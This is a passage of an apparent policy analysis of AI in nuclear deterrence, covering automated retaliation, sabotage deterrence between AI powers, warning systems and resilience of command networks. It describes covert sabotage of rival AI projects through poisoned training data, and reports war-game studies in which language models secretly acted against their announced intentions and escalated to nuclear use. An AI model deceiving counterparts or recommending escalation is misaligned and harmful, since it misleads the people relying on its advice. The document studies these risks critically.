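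On the fourth day, B fears that A will kill its leader or cut the leader's communications, so it authorises twenty missile commanders to fire if they lose contact. Killing the leader would no longer prevent retaliation. But if each commander has a 0.1 per cent chance of firing by mistake during the crisis, there is about a 2 per cent chance that at least one will. Schwartz and Horowitz note in *Out of the Loop* (2025) that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also delegated launch authority in some circumstances.

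A intercepts B's radio traffic, learns of the new orders and raises its estimate of the chance of an unprovoked attack from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. By Schelling's calculation, this increase matters only if A's leaders think a surprise attack would be almost as good as peace. If they believe their own boast and set h at 0.98, the calculation implies that they should attack, because the estimate now exceeds the limit of 2 per cent.

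On the fifth day, B receives a warning of incoming missiles from a faulty sensor. B's officers would ordinarily suspect the sensor, but after four days of watching A prepare, they are much more likely to believe it.

B might have avoided the first misunderstanding by keeping some launchers in the field all year, so that sending out more would have looked less like preparation for war.

### More weapons and the fear of falling behind

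Building more weapons is a slower reaction and carries little immediate risk of a mistaken launch. It restores deterrence if the new weapons can survive an attack; otherwise, it mostly gives the rival more targets and a reason to build more weapons too.

AI may make such arms races harder to stop, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). China has long deterred the United States with far fewer warheads, now about 16 per cent as many. But officials seem to see AI as a race in which second place is worth nothing, so they would not accept being that far behind. They also can't count a rival's AI capability the way they can count its missiles. Even with aircraft and missiles, American officials in the 1950s wrongly believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour.

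### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A state that fears what a rival's AI will be able to do in a few years may prefer to attack the rival's AI programme first. Similarly, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before it produced a bomb. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning this temptation into a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

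Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals, because it could either dominate them or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a state that expected this would not try to build superintelligence. They think this already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers.

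Their escalation ladder begins with spying. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with training data or degrade a model during training. After that come open cyberattacks on a datacentre's cooling or power, then missile strikes on the datacentre, and finally wider hostilities. They doubt that a state could protect itself by putting its datacentre underground. A buried datacentre would take three to five times as long to build, would push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

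To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to agree not to fortify datacentres, much as the 1972 treaty limited missile defences. They also want states to build datacentres far from cities and agree on which acts would bring which responses. Inspections would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services, and an AI inspector might one day examine a rival's code and report only whether the code broke the rules.

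*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual threats of sabotage could curb a race by slowing both sides. Its main objection is that developers may learn to protect their projects from hackers and insiders, leaving missile strikes as the only credible threat. That would be dangerously unstable.

A state with survivable nuclear weapons can wait until it is sure it has been attacked before it retaliates, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, while the state is still guessing how close the rival is. The more it fears a sudden breakthrough, the earlier it has to act and the weaker its evidence will be.

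Secrecy weakens the proposal too. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes sabotage harder to detect. A developer might also mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage and retaliate. Hidden sabotage does little to deter, since the victim does not know it happened.

A state might preserve its second-strike capability by using sabotage to slow the AI that threatens it. Spying and minor cyberattacks might do this without starting a war. A missile strike on a datacentre probably would start one, because the victim would detect the launch by satellite before knowing whether the warhead was nuclear.

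### The case for and against automated retaliation

Automated retaliation means a machine launches nuclear weapons, or passes on the authority to launch them, without a new decision by the country's leader. It differs from automated warning, in which software reports an attack and people decide what to do, and from AI advice, in which software recommends a course of action. The three carry very different risks, though public debate often groups them together as "AI in nuclear command".

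Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made the best-known case for automated retaliation in 2019, and have since repeated it. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise it, hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones leave so little time that a first strike could disable American command before the president gave an order. The United States might therefore need an AI-based system to guarantee retaliation. An attacker would then gain nothing by killing the president. The president might also feel less pressure to act on a doubtful alarm, knowing that retaliation would follow anyway.

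The Soviet Union's Perimeter system came close to this. Once officers had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and then found no working link to the leadership, it gave launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. A person still had to decide whether to launch, and only after bombs had gone off. That made Perimeter less prone to false alarms than launch on warning.

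Two Soviet episodes from 1983 show what could go wrong if a machine controlled missiles and nobody could question its warnings. In September, the early-warning system reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report to be a computer error and did not pass it on. The Soviet Union also used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their view of the United States as aggressive, and its biased results contributed to a war scare. Soviet commanders raised the readiness of their nuclear forces during the NATO exercise Able Archer.

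Better AI would not remove these problems. There has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states, so engineers have no real examples to train or test a launch system on. An enemy, or a third country that wanted a war between two others, might feed the system false data. People might also be too slow to stop the system. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes, though share prices, unlike a destroyed city, can recover.

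The United States would gain little from such a system, because its submarine crews can wait days before retaliating. A state with few weapons, vulnerable leaders and no submarines at sea would gain more, but it would probably be less able to test the system properly.

### Would an automated threat frighten anyone?

A state could also use automation to coerce an enemy. Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if a certain number comes up. Its owner tells the enemy that the box will run until the enemy gives in, and that nobody can stop it before then. The enemy might not believe that the owner would start a war on purpose, but it would believe that the machine might start one. Schelling thought that a more automatic box might be safer, because the enemy would have less reason to hold out in the hope that the owner would back down.

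Schwartz and Horowitz tested a modern version of this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Respondents first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or another European country. In one version of the threat, Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if it detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Members of the public read one version, and members of parliament (MPs) read both.

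Explicit threats worked better than the vague one. In the first study, the share of respondents who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO acted rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The table shows what automation added to an explicit threat.

| | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
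|---|---|---|---|
| Did nuclear use seem more likely if NATO acted? | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |
| Were respondents less willing to defy the threat? | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |
| Did accidental nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 13 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |

The second and third studies used milder wording. They left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision.

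In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) summarise their results as showing that automation made threats more credible and made people more willing to back down. Only the first study clearly showed both effects. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent with or without automation, but were still less willing to defy the automated threat, by 9 percentage points, or about ten MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify.

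The experiments also made the threat unusually easy to believe. Respondents learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government could seldom be so sure, and a leader making the threat might lie about whether the system was on. Automating a launch would also expose the threatening state to the same risk of an accident as its target. In the first study, explicit threats of both kinds increased support for higher British military spending, so a state that made such a threat might face a stronger enemy later.

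### Can better warning calm a crisis?

A warning system can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking aircraft, as Schelling puts it in *The Strategy of Conflict*. For a given budget, adjusting the system to make one mistake less often makes the other more common. More money or ingenuity can reduce both, and this is the best argument for using AI.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways software could help check missile warnings. The software could use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, compare its heat with that of earlier launches, and detect faulty sensors. In 2024 the American company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the first of these tasks, to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force.

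How much a leader should trust an alarm depends on the false-alarm rate and on how likely an attack seemed before it. For a system that detects 99 per cent of real attacks, the table shows the chance that an alarm is real.

| Chance of a false alarm each day | In peacetime, with a one-in-a-million chance of attack each day | In a severe crisis, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of attack each day |
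|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 91% |

The better system can make accidental nuclear war more likely. Suppose a leader will fire only if an attack seems at least 80 per cent likely. An alarm from the worse system is never enough on its own to make the leader fire, but in a crisis a single alarm from the better system is. The chance of a false alarm over ten days is about 0.1 per cent, so the leader now has the same chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. If the leader's weapons could survive an attack, it would be much safer to use the better warning to alert the forces and then wait for the first explosion.

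Good early warning is also useful when it detects no attack. If B's leader in the island crisis had trusted the early-warning network to detect any attack, the absence of an alert would have been a reason not to act on rumours about A's plans. By improving early warning, AI could weaken the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

Hypersonic gliders cut the time for checking a warning and choosing a response from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten, according to AI Frontiers. A state whose satellites can see the launch may have longer, because gliders are not much faster than ballistic missiles. But gliders can change course, so their target may stay unclear until late in the flight. AI could give leaders back a few minutes by analysing sensor data faster, unless commanders use those minutes to speed up their own plans.

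Leaders need time in a crisis because they tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials considered many of their most dangerous options in the first days and later rejected them. They would not have had time to reconsider in a crisis that lasted twenty minutes.

Automation bias adds to the risk. An officer in Petrov's position who had seen an AI system give a thousand correct reports might not question the next one. SIPRI warns that recommendations from a system whose reasoning is hidden can bias a commander towards acting, even in a conventional war. Agahi cites the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, in which the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. A strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Agahi presents the strike as a warning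 about relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them.

AI Frontiers argues that such fears are misplaced for nuclear decisions because political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to defer to a machine. This is a good reason to doubt that a president would simply obey an AI system, but it is less reassuring about the staff who prepare the president's briefing. If they use AI to summarise the intelligence and draft the options, it can influence the decision without the president consulting it.

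### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models behave as leaders of two nuclear-armed states. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

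At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 16. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. When one side threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. All-out war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation randomly made some nuclear actions more extreme to represent accidents.

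GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, usually after showing restraint while its opponent escalated. In games with a deadline, it was much more willing to use nuclear weapons and won six of eight. Testing it only in open-ended games would have made it look much safer than it was.

The game's rules are a simpler explanation for much of the AI's behavior than the one in news reports, which treated the results as a sign that AI is more willing than people to start a nuclear war. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap in escalation, and a side that gained enough territory won. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so using a tactical nuclear weapon was often a good move. The instructions also described one leader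 as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and some scenarios included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again.

The games are also weak evidence about governments because no real cities were at stake and the models had no advisers to argue with or public to answer to. No people played the same game for comparison. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

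Two later studies suggest that models' answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. The models only had to recommend an action and had no territory to win. They recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers on escalation, depending on the model, and almost all of these were threats. When asked the same question five times with the options shuffled, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts.

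Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language used could affect whether a model recommended a nuclear strike. The models advised a country that was already winning and could destroy a defenceless opponent without risk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a strike in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. With the prompt kept in English, it did so in 93 per cent of runs when told to do all its reasoning in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models recommended a strike in most runs regardless of language.

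These results are weak evidence about whether a government would use nuclear weapons, but they are a good reason not to rely on a language model's advice in a crisis. An official might never know that mentioning a deadline, changing the language or just asking again could produce a different recommendation.

### What armed forces are known to use

No government is known to let AI decide on a nuclear launch, and most nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of that decision. The known uses of AI are more limited. Kristensen and Korda describe its use in maintenance, training and monitoring. American early-warning systems also use partly automated software to detect and track possible missile launches, and human operators interpret the results. In 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence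 to identify threats that analysts might miss.

AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This fits a system in which only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch. But a country would be unlikely to advertise its most secret nuclear projects, so the absence of public requests is only weak evidence that China isn't working on AI for nuclear decisions.

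Autonomy may enter nuclear forces first through the weapons themselves. According to SIPRI, Russia's nuclear-armed Poseidon drone will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. A leader would still decide whether to launch it, but might have no reliable way to recall it.

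## Making nuclear forces and their command more resilient

A government that fears being disarmed can invest in resilience, the ability of its forces and networks to keep doing their essential work under attack and recover afterward. Resilience is different from the ability to hit back harder. Suppose a state has 100 single-warhead missiles in silos, and an attack would destroy 90 of them. If it puts three warheads on each missile, 30 warheads will survive instead of 10, but the attacker can still destroy nine-tenths of the force, and each silo becomes a more valuable target. If the state instead hides the missiles well enough for half to survive, it keeps 50 warheads without building any new ones.

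Active defence, which means shooting down incoming weapons, can help a missile base survive, but a rival may suspect that the interceptors are really meant to stop its own retaliation. Decoys and spare radio links do not give it this reason for suspicion, because they cannot stop missiles.

A network can be resilient even if its parts are easy to destroy. If an enemy shoots down a communication satellite, the network will keep working if other satellites take over the traffic. In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Hays (2026) wants command networks that lose capacity gradually instead of collapsing when one part fails.

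Fetter and Sankaran find that the technologies that threaten nuclear forces can also protect them. An attacker can use cheap satellites to search for mobile launchers and AI to search radio traffic for missile crews. A defender can use such satellites to carry warnings and orders, and AI to generate false traffic.

### Protecting the weapons

The table compares the main investments. The times are rough, and the last column assumes that the rival can see what is being built.

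| Investment | Threat it answers | How soon it could help | How a rival might see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quieter, better protected submarines | Tracking at sea or from port | A decade or more for a new class, less for escorts and seabed sensors | Mostly harmless, unless the boats patrol near its coast |
| More launchers in the field | A strike on garrisons | Days, if the launchers exist | Alarming if they all leave during a crisis |
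| Decoys and camouflage | Satellites and sonar | Weeks to months | Little threat, though it may overestimate the force |
| Varied delivery systems | A defence or sensor that defeats one kind of weapon | Years | New weapons to guard against |
| Spare command posts and links | Attacks on leaders and communications | Years | Little threat |
| Large satellite constellations | The loss of a few vital satellites | Years | Alarming if the satellites can also find launchers |
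| AI-assisted software repair | Cyberattack | Hours to find a flaw, longer to approve the repair | Little threat |

New submarines take the longest. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031. The country wants to keep the class in service until late in the century, so the designers have to make the submarines quiet enough to escape sensors that don't exist yet.

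Navies can improve existing boats sooner. They already demagnetise hulls, and Fetter and Sankaran report that such measures are commonly assumed to remove 95 to 99 per cent of a submarine's magnetic field. Because the field weakens with the cube of distance, removing 99 per cent cuts a magnetic detector's range to a little over a fifth. A submarine could also release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys. Some would imitate the boat's field, and others would mask it with stronger, changing fields.

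A state with a small fleet gains a lot from having another boat at sea. In the earlier example, ten enemy submarines that could each detect Britain's one boat at 2 kilometres had a 13 per cent chance of finding it during a patrol. With two British boats at sea, the chance of finding both would be 1.7 per cent. But Britain needs four submarines to keep one on patrol, so it would probably have to buy several more. Better sensors and escorts near its base would be cheaper and make it harder for an enemy to wait there and follow a boat out to sea.

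A state can make its launchers less vulnerable to attack without new technology by keeping more of them in the field all year. Li and von Hippel both favoured this for existing forces. It requires more crews, fuel and guards, and it raises the risk of accidents. The crews also have to communicate with their commanders without revealing their position, which they can do with very short transmissions, changing frequencies, landlines or lasers.

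Fetter and Sankaran think a state could simply and cheaply add hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one, and use generative AI to make the decoys' traffic convincing. With 200 decoys for each of 100 launchers, an attacker would have 20,100 signals to check. But in peacetime, a rival that mistakes some decoys for real launchers may build more weapons in response.

States can also vary how they deliver their warheads. Hypersonic gliders fly at altitudes of 40 to 50 kilometres, and the interceptors that defend the United States against long-range missiles cannot hit anything below 100 kilometres. Fetter and Sankaran expect the gliders to strengthen deterrence by reassuring Russia and China that they could retaliate through those defences.

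The same gliders could make American leaders more nervous. Under current American doctrine, both satellites and radars must detect an attack before the president can launch silo missiles on warning. Radars detect a glider late because it flies low. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a Russian glider aimed at the missile base at Minot, North Dakota, would leave the president about two minutes to decide after radar confirmation, compared with 14 for an ordinary warhead. If Russia deployed hundreds of gliders, the United States might stop waiting for radar confirmation, which would remove a safeguard against false alarms. It could replace that confirmation with a second kind of satellite that tracks the hot glider itself, but both warnings would then depend on infrared sensors in orbit.

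Variety protects a force only against weaknesses that its weapons do not share. Suppose a state has three kinds of delivery system, and a rival has a 10 per cent chance of finding a way to defeat each. If the weaknesses are unrelated, the chance of losing the use of all three is 0.1 per cent. But if all three receive their orders through a network that the rival has a 5 per cent chance of disabling, the chance of losing the use of all three rises to 5.1 per cent. A fourth delivery system would add almost no protection, and the state would do better to improve the network.

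### Command posts, satellites and software

The United States keeps airborne command posts in case an attack destroys those on the ground. The E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, can carry the president. The E-6B trails a long wire antenna to send orders to submarines, and its crew can launch land-based missiles if the ground control centres are gone. Hays points out that these aircraft still need airbases, refuelling and safe airspace. He describes proposals to spread their work among smaller aircraft, drones and satellites, but cites a warning in a 2008 official review against leaving gaps during such a change.

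A gap of that kind is already possible. The navy is extending the E-6B's life until 2038 and buying a new aircraft, the E-130J, to communicate with submarines. The Pentagon requested $1.2 billion for this work in 2026. But the E-130J will not replace the E-6B as a flying command post. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the Pentagon was still studying in 2025 what should fill that role.

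The biggest change could come from redesigning satellite networks. General John Hyten, a former head of the US nuclear forces, called the large, high-orbit satellites that now provide warning "big, fat, juicy targets". Fetter and Sankaran suggest using thousands of small satellites in low orbits instead. With 30,000 satellites like those of SpaceX's Starlink network, about two dozen would be high above the horizon at any point on Earth. If an enemy destroyed 90 per cent of them at random, a user would still have at least one in view about 92 per cent of the time, and would not wait long for another during the gaps.

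At Starlink's price of about $250,000 each, the 30,000 satellites would cost $7.5 billion. Launching them 60 at a time would take 500 Falcon 9 launches, which would cost roughly another $33 billion at current prices. SpaceX hopes to fit 400 on its new Starship rocket, which would cut the number of launches to 75. By comparison, the US Space Force awarded a $2.8 billion contract in 2025 for the first two satellites of its next nuclear communication system. The same money would buy about 11,000 Starlink satellites, though not ones designed and tested for nuclear war.

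The calculation about losing 90 per cent also assumes that satellites fail one at a time. Hays notes that Russia may be planning to put nuclear weapons in low orbit, where the radiation from an explosion could damage many satellites at once. An enemy could also attack the equipment that uses the satellites. Just before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russian hackers made modems on the Viasat satellite network unusable. Ukraine still defended itself, and Fetter and Sankaran count more than 100 later cyberattacks on satellite systems in the war, none as sophisticated. They infer that such attacks may work only once and best as a surprise, so a government that fears a surprise attack still has reason to worry about them. For nuclear orders, a large constellation is safest when it supplements older radio links that work differently.

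A large constellation could also make a conventional war less dangerous, because losing one of several thousand satellites would not look like the start of a nuclear attack. Rivals would worry more about what else the satellites carried, because adding radar could let a state use its warning network to hunt mobile launchers.

AI-assisted repair is one way to counter cyberattacks. The Pentagon has found serious cyber vulnerabilities in several of its newest weapons, including the Columbia submarine and the Sentinel missile, so replacing old equipment does not remove the problem. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is developing software agents that defend networks without waiting for a human operator. Hays suggests that similar tools could reroute messages around jamming.

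An AI model may find a software flaw in hours, but operators then have to prove that the repair works. A bad repair installed everywhere at once could cut off communications just as an attack would, so operators would be wise to update one communication route at a time and leave the others on the old version. A rival has little reason to fear such repairs, except that they might block its spying.

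### Los Alamos and the two clocks

Three researchers connected with Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, doubt that a government can protect weapons that are slow to build against discoveries that AI makes quickly. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) describes defence planning as relying on two clocks, one for how fast a government develops weapons and one for how fast science gives its enemies new options. Planners could work decades ahead because the two ran at roughly the same pace, but AI is now speeding up the second.

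Their examples come from civilian science. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations. If computing speed doubled every 18 months, better hardware alone would not produce that speedup until 2045. Another AI system found nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, a task that would have taken 160 years at the earlier rate of about 2,500 a year.

They also argue that AI changes the economics of research. For example, a faster way to factor large numbers would break some widely used codes. Six specialists searching for one, at $20,000 a month each, would cost about $1.4 million a year and might produce one promising idea. AI agents can generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars, or about 30 cents each, so the search is worth running even if each AI idea is a million times less likely to succeed. Generous and colleagues call this "scientific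 strip-mining", and it works only where checking an idea is cheap.

Modifying a warhead typically takes a decade, and a new submarine class takes longer. If a rival's AI found a new weakness every year or two, the United States could not repair its forces fast enough. Generous and colleagues are also unsure whether any credible modification would protect current systems against weaknesses found by AI.

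Generous and colleagues think it would be safer to prepare many different ways of retaliating. The United States has developed weapons that it chose not to deploy, and an enemy would need different methods to defeat them than it would against current American forces. They do not name these weapons, but one known example is the manoeuvring warhead. American engineers developed it in the 1970s, but the government left it off its long-range missiles because ordinary warheads could already get past Soviet defences. AI could help find more such options. Generous and colleagues admit that this could start a destabilising arms race, since a rival would have to prepare for every option and might develop its own in reply.

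Generous and colleagues also want a national effort to find AI-enabled threats before an enemy does. An "AI Factory for Defense Science" would give the national laboratories enough computing power to run huge numbers of AI agents on military problems. The laboratories would work closely with AI companies and use each powerful new model to look for threats before similar models became widely available. Generous and colleagues guess that adversaries are already generating and testing tens of thousands of possible military breakthroughs a week, or soon will be, but they offer no evidence for this. They argue that without a comparable effort, the United States could not know what such a search might find.

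The proposal is most convincing for software and codes, where a computer can check an answer and engineers can often repair the flaw. It is much less convincing for submarines. Generous and colleagues include new ways to identify undersea vehicles among the problems that are easy to check, but a computer can only score a new method on recordings, so a navy would still have to test it at sea. Better software also won't make a faint sound travel farther. Their claim that it might be impossible to stay ahead of an adversary is therefore too broad.

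Early warning of a vulnerability also helps only if someone can act on it. If the laboratories found a way to track Columbia-class submarines, the navy might need ten years to respond. Meanwhile, the United States would hold a secret that could be used to destroy other countries' deterrents as well as its own. A spy might steal it, and a rival that knew about the programme could reasonably suspect that its purpose was to find targets. The government could reduce these dangers by studying possible remedies alongside each threat and deciding in advance who may see the results.

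The researchers also have an institutional interest, since their own laboratory would receive some of the new computers. But Shaw and colleagues share their doubts about the present plans, and concluded from their interviews that American modernisation should emphasise innovation over replacing Cold War systems. They want Congress to set up a commission on nuclear security innovation and find new ways to bring in commercial companies. Gebara (2026), testifying to Congress for the US Air Force, warned of "sudden and unpredictable strategic shifts" caused by rivals' progress in conventional, space and cyber weapons, but presented the existing modernisation programme as the answer.

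Better survivability would not solve every problem that Generous and colleagues raise. They fear that AI could make some cyber or biological attacks impossible to trace, and a government that does not know who attacked it cannot retaliate, however many of its missiles survive.

### Replacing the command network

The United States is already replacing much of its NC3 network, on which all its nuclear weapons depend. CBO (2025) put the cost of all American nuclear forces at $946 billion for 2025–2034. This includes $309 billion for new delivery systems and their weapons, and $79 billion, or about 8 per cent of the total, for modernising command, communications and early warning.

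Money may not be the main obstacle. Estimates of the number of separate systems in the network range from 150 to 250, and several organisations share responsibility for them. Hays thinks this makes it hard to set priorities, and some members of Congress doubt that the Pentagon gives NC3 enough priority. Progress on nuclear modernisation more generally is uneven. In July 2026 ExchangeMonitor's *GAO* (2026) reported that government auditors found several programmes moving forward while the air force was still restructuring the troubled Sentinel missile programme.

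Hays identifies two gaps in American warning systems. The United States closed south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, and in 2021 China tested a weapon that travels partly around the Earth and could approach from the south. The United States has also fallen behind in modernising the sensors that detect nuclear explosions, even though a leader would rely on them if they decided to wait for the first explosion before retaliating.

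Before the Pentagon uses a satellite or any other system for nuclear command, it certifies that the system will work exactly as intended, even under attack. This is feasible for a few purpose-built satellites but much harder for a changing mixture of military and commercial ones. Hays thinks companies and agencies are launching these faster than anyone can answer the questions about certifying them. Officers need to decide in advance which satellites to trust if a certified one detects nothing but fifty cheaper ones indicate a launch.

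Other governments publish much less. China has built the fast satellite warning system described earlier, which would support launch on warning. Vladimir Putin said in 2022 that Russia's nuclear doctrine was based on launch on warning, but Fetter and Sankaran say it is not known whether Russia waits for radar to confirm what its satellites detect. A country that does not wait is more exposed to a single faulty sensor, so outsiders lack one of the facts they most need to judge the danger of a launch on a false alarm.

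### Checking AI before it enters the network

A resilient network must also avoid starting a war by mistake. In 1979 a training tape caused American warning computers to report a Soviet attack, and in 1980 a failed chip did the same. The Pentagon afterwards told its forces to look for two independent sources of warning that use different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. AI could weaken that safeguard if one model processes the data from both, because an error in the model could make two working sensors appear to confirm an attack that is not happening.

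Fail-safe reviews are meant to catch such problems. They are regular, independent examinations of how a country's nuclear weapons might be used through accident, misunderstanding or unauthorised action. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, called on every nuclear-armed state to carry out new reviews that take account of AI.

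NTI argues that promising to keep a human in charge is not enough when AI already influences the intelligence they rely on. Earlier reviewers could assume that engineers had tested a system adequately and that it would behave as designed, but those assumptions may not hold for AI. NTI also finds that the people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand the models, so a review team would need people from both groups.

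In the 1990s the Pentagon found an electronic back door through which outsiders could have sent launch orders to American missile submarines. An independent team might find similarly serious flaws today, but it would need access to some of a country's most closely guarded secrets, and rivals would probably never see its findings.

FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes something narrower for the United States, a standard test that AI would have to undergo before entering NC3 or the work of maintaining warheads. The test would cover three dangers:

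- The model might state false information with confidence. Testers would measure how often this happened on realistic military data.
- Operators might trust the model too much. Testers would watch them use it when they were tired, distracted or under pressure.
- An enemy might corrupt or deceive the model. Specialists would attack it to see how both the software and its operators responded.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposes a test for uses of AI in nuclear forces. Using AI to study ageing warheads would face less scrutiny than using it for early warning, though a leak could still reveal weapons secrets. Five defence and nuclear offices would write the test, and US Strategic Command, which operates the nuclear forces, would apply it with the Pentagon's AI office. FAS also wants the AI office and DARPA to join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees nuclear modernisation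 and has no members who specialise in AI.

This would be cheap compared with the weapons, and testing tired operators could reveal failures that testing the model alone would miss. The main weakness is that Strategic Command would help judge tools it wants to use; its commander told Congress in 2025 that it will use AI to speed up human decisions. The independent reviews NTI proposes would be a useful check on this conflict of interest. But no test can include a real nuclear attack, so officials should not remove a backup because of a good result.

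### Protecting weapons without losing control of them

Some measures that make weapons harder to destroy also make them easier to misuse, such as the former American practice of keeping armed bombers in the air. Hays recounts that in the early 1960s air force leaders authorised aggressive flights near Soviet borders without the president's explicit approval. Concern about control led the government to fit coded locks to nuclear weapons. The locks make unauthorised use much harder, but they also prevent the crew of a surviving bomber from using its weapons if the code never arrives.

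Nuclear planners call this the "always/never" problem. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and never otherwise. To see the trade-off, suppose a country has three command posts that can send a launch order. Each has a 0.1 per cent chance of sending an unauthorised order during a crisis, and the posts fail or send unauthorised orders independently of one another.

| Posts that must agree | Chance that no order can go out if each post has a 20% chance of being destroyed | The same if each has a 5% chance | Chance of an unauthorised order |
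|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.8% | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| Any two | 10.4% | 0.7% | 0.0003% |
| All three | 48.8% | 14.3% | One in a billion |

If its command posts are fragile, a government may feel it has to let any one of them order a launch. If it makes the posts sturdier, it can require two to agree and still be about as sure of retaliating, while an unauthorised launch becomes a thousand times less likely. Physical protection can therefore strengthen control, whereas delegating launch authority improves survivability but weakens control. The advantage shrinks if the posts share a weakness, for instance if the same forged message could deceive officers in two of them.

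AI could weaken control without anyone deciding to delegate it. Hays warns that software rerouting messages around damage might leave out an important decision-maker by mistake. The network would look resilient because orders were still getting through, but the wrong people might be giving them. Engineers could prevent this by letting the software choose among radio links but not change whose approval an order requires.

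### When protection looks like preparation for attack

Submarines can cause the same misunderstanding as the launchers in the island crisis. If a country sends its spare submarines to sea for safety, an enemy sees more missiles leaving port, some of which might soon be close to its coast. The country can make this less alarming by keeping a steady number of submarines at sea in peacetime and arming them with long-range missiles, so that they can stay far from the enemy's coast.

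Better navigation is less likely to reassure an adversary, because it can also make missiles more accurate. Fetter and Sankaran expect that within 10 to 20 years, quantum sensors could let submarines navigate precisely without satellite signals. This would protect them against jamming and let them stay hidden for longer. The same sensors, if small enough to fit in a missile, could guide manoeuvring warheads to within a few metres of a silo.

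Such accuracy would allow much smaller warheads and greatly reduce the deaths from an attack on silos alone. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a full first strike, which would also hit bomber bases and buried command posts, would still kill several million people. A rival that learns of the new sensors cannot easily tell whether they are going into submarines or warheads. It may have to judge from missile flight tests, where a warhead that steers itself in the last minute of flight is a worrying sign.

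## Making conventional forces and the networks they rely on more resilient

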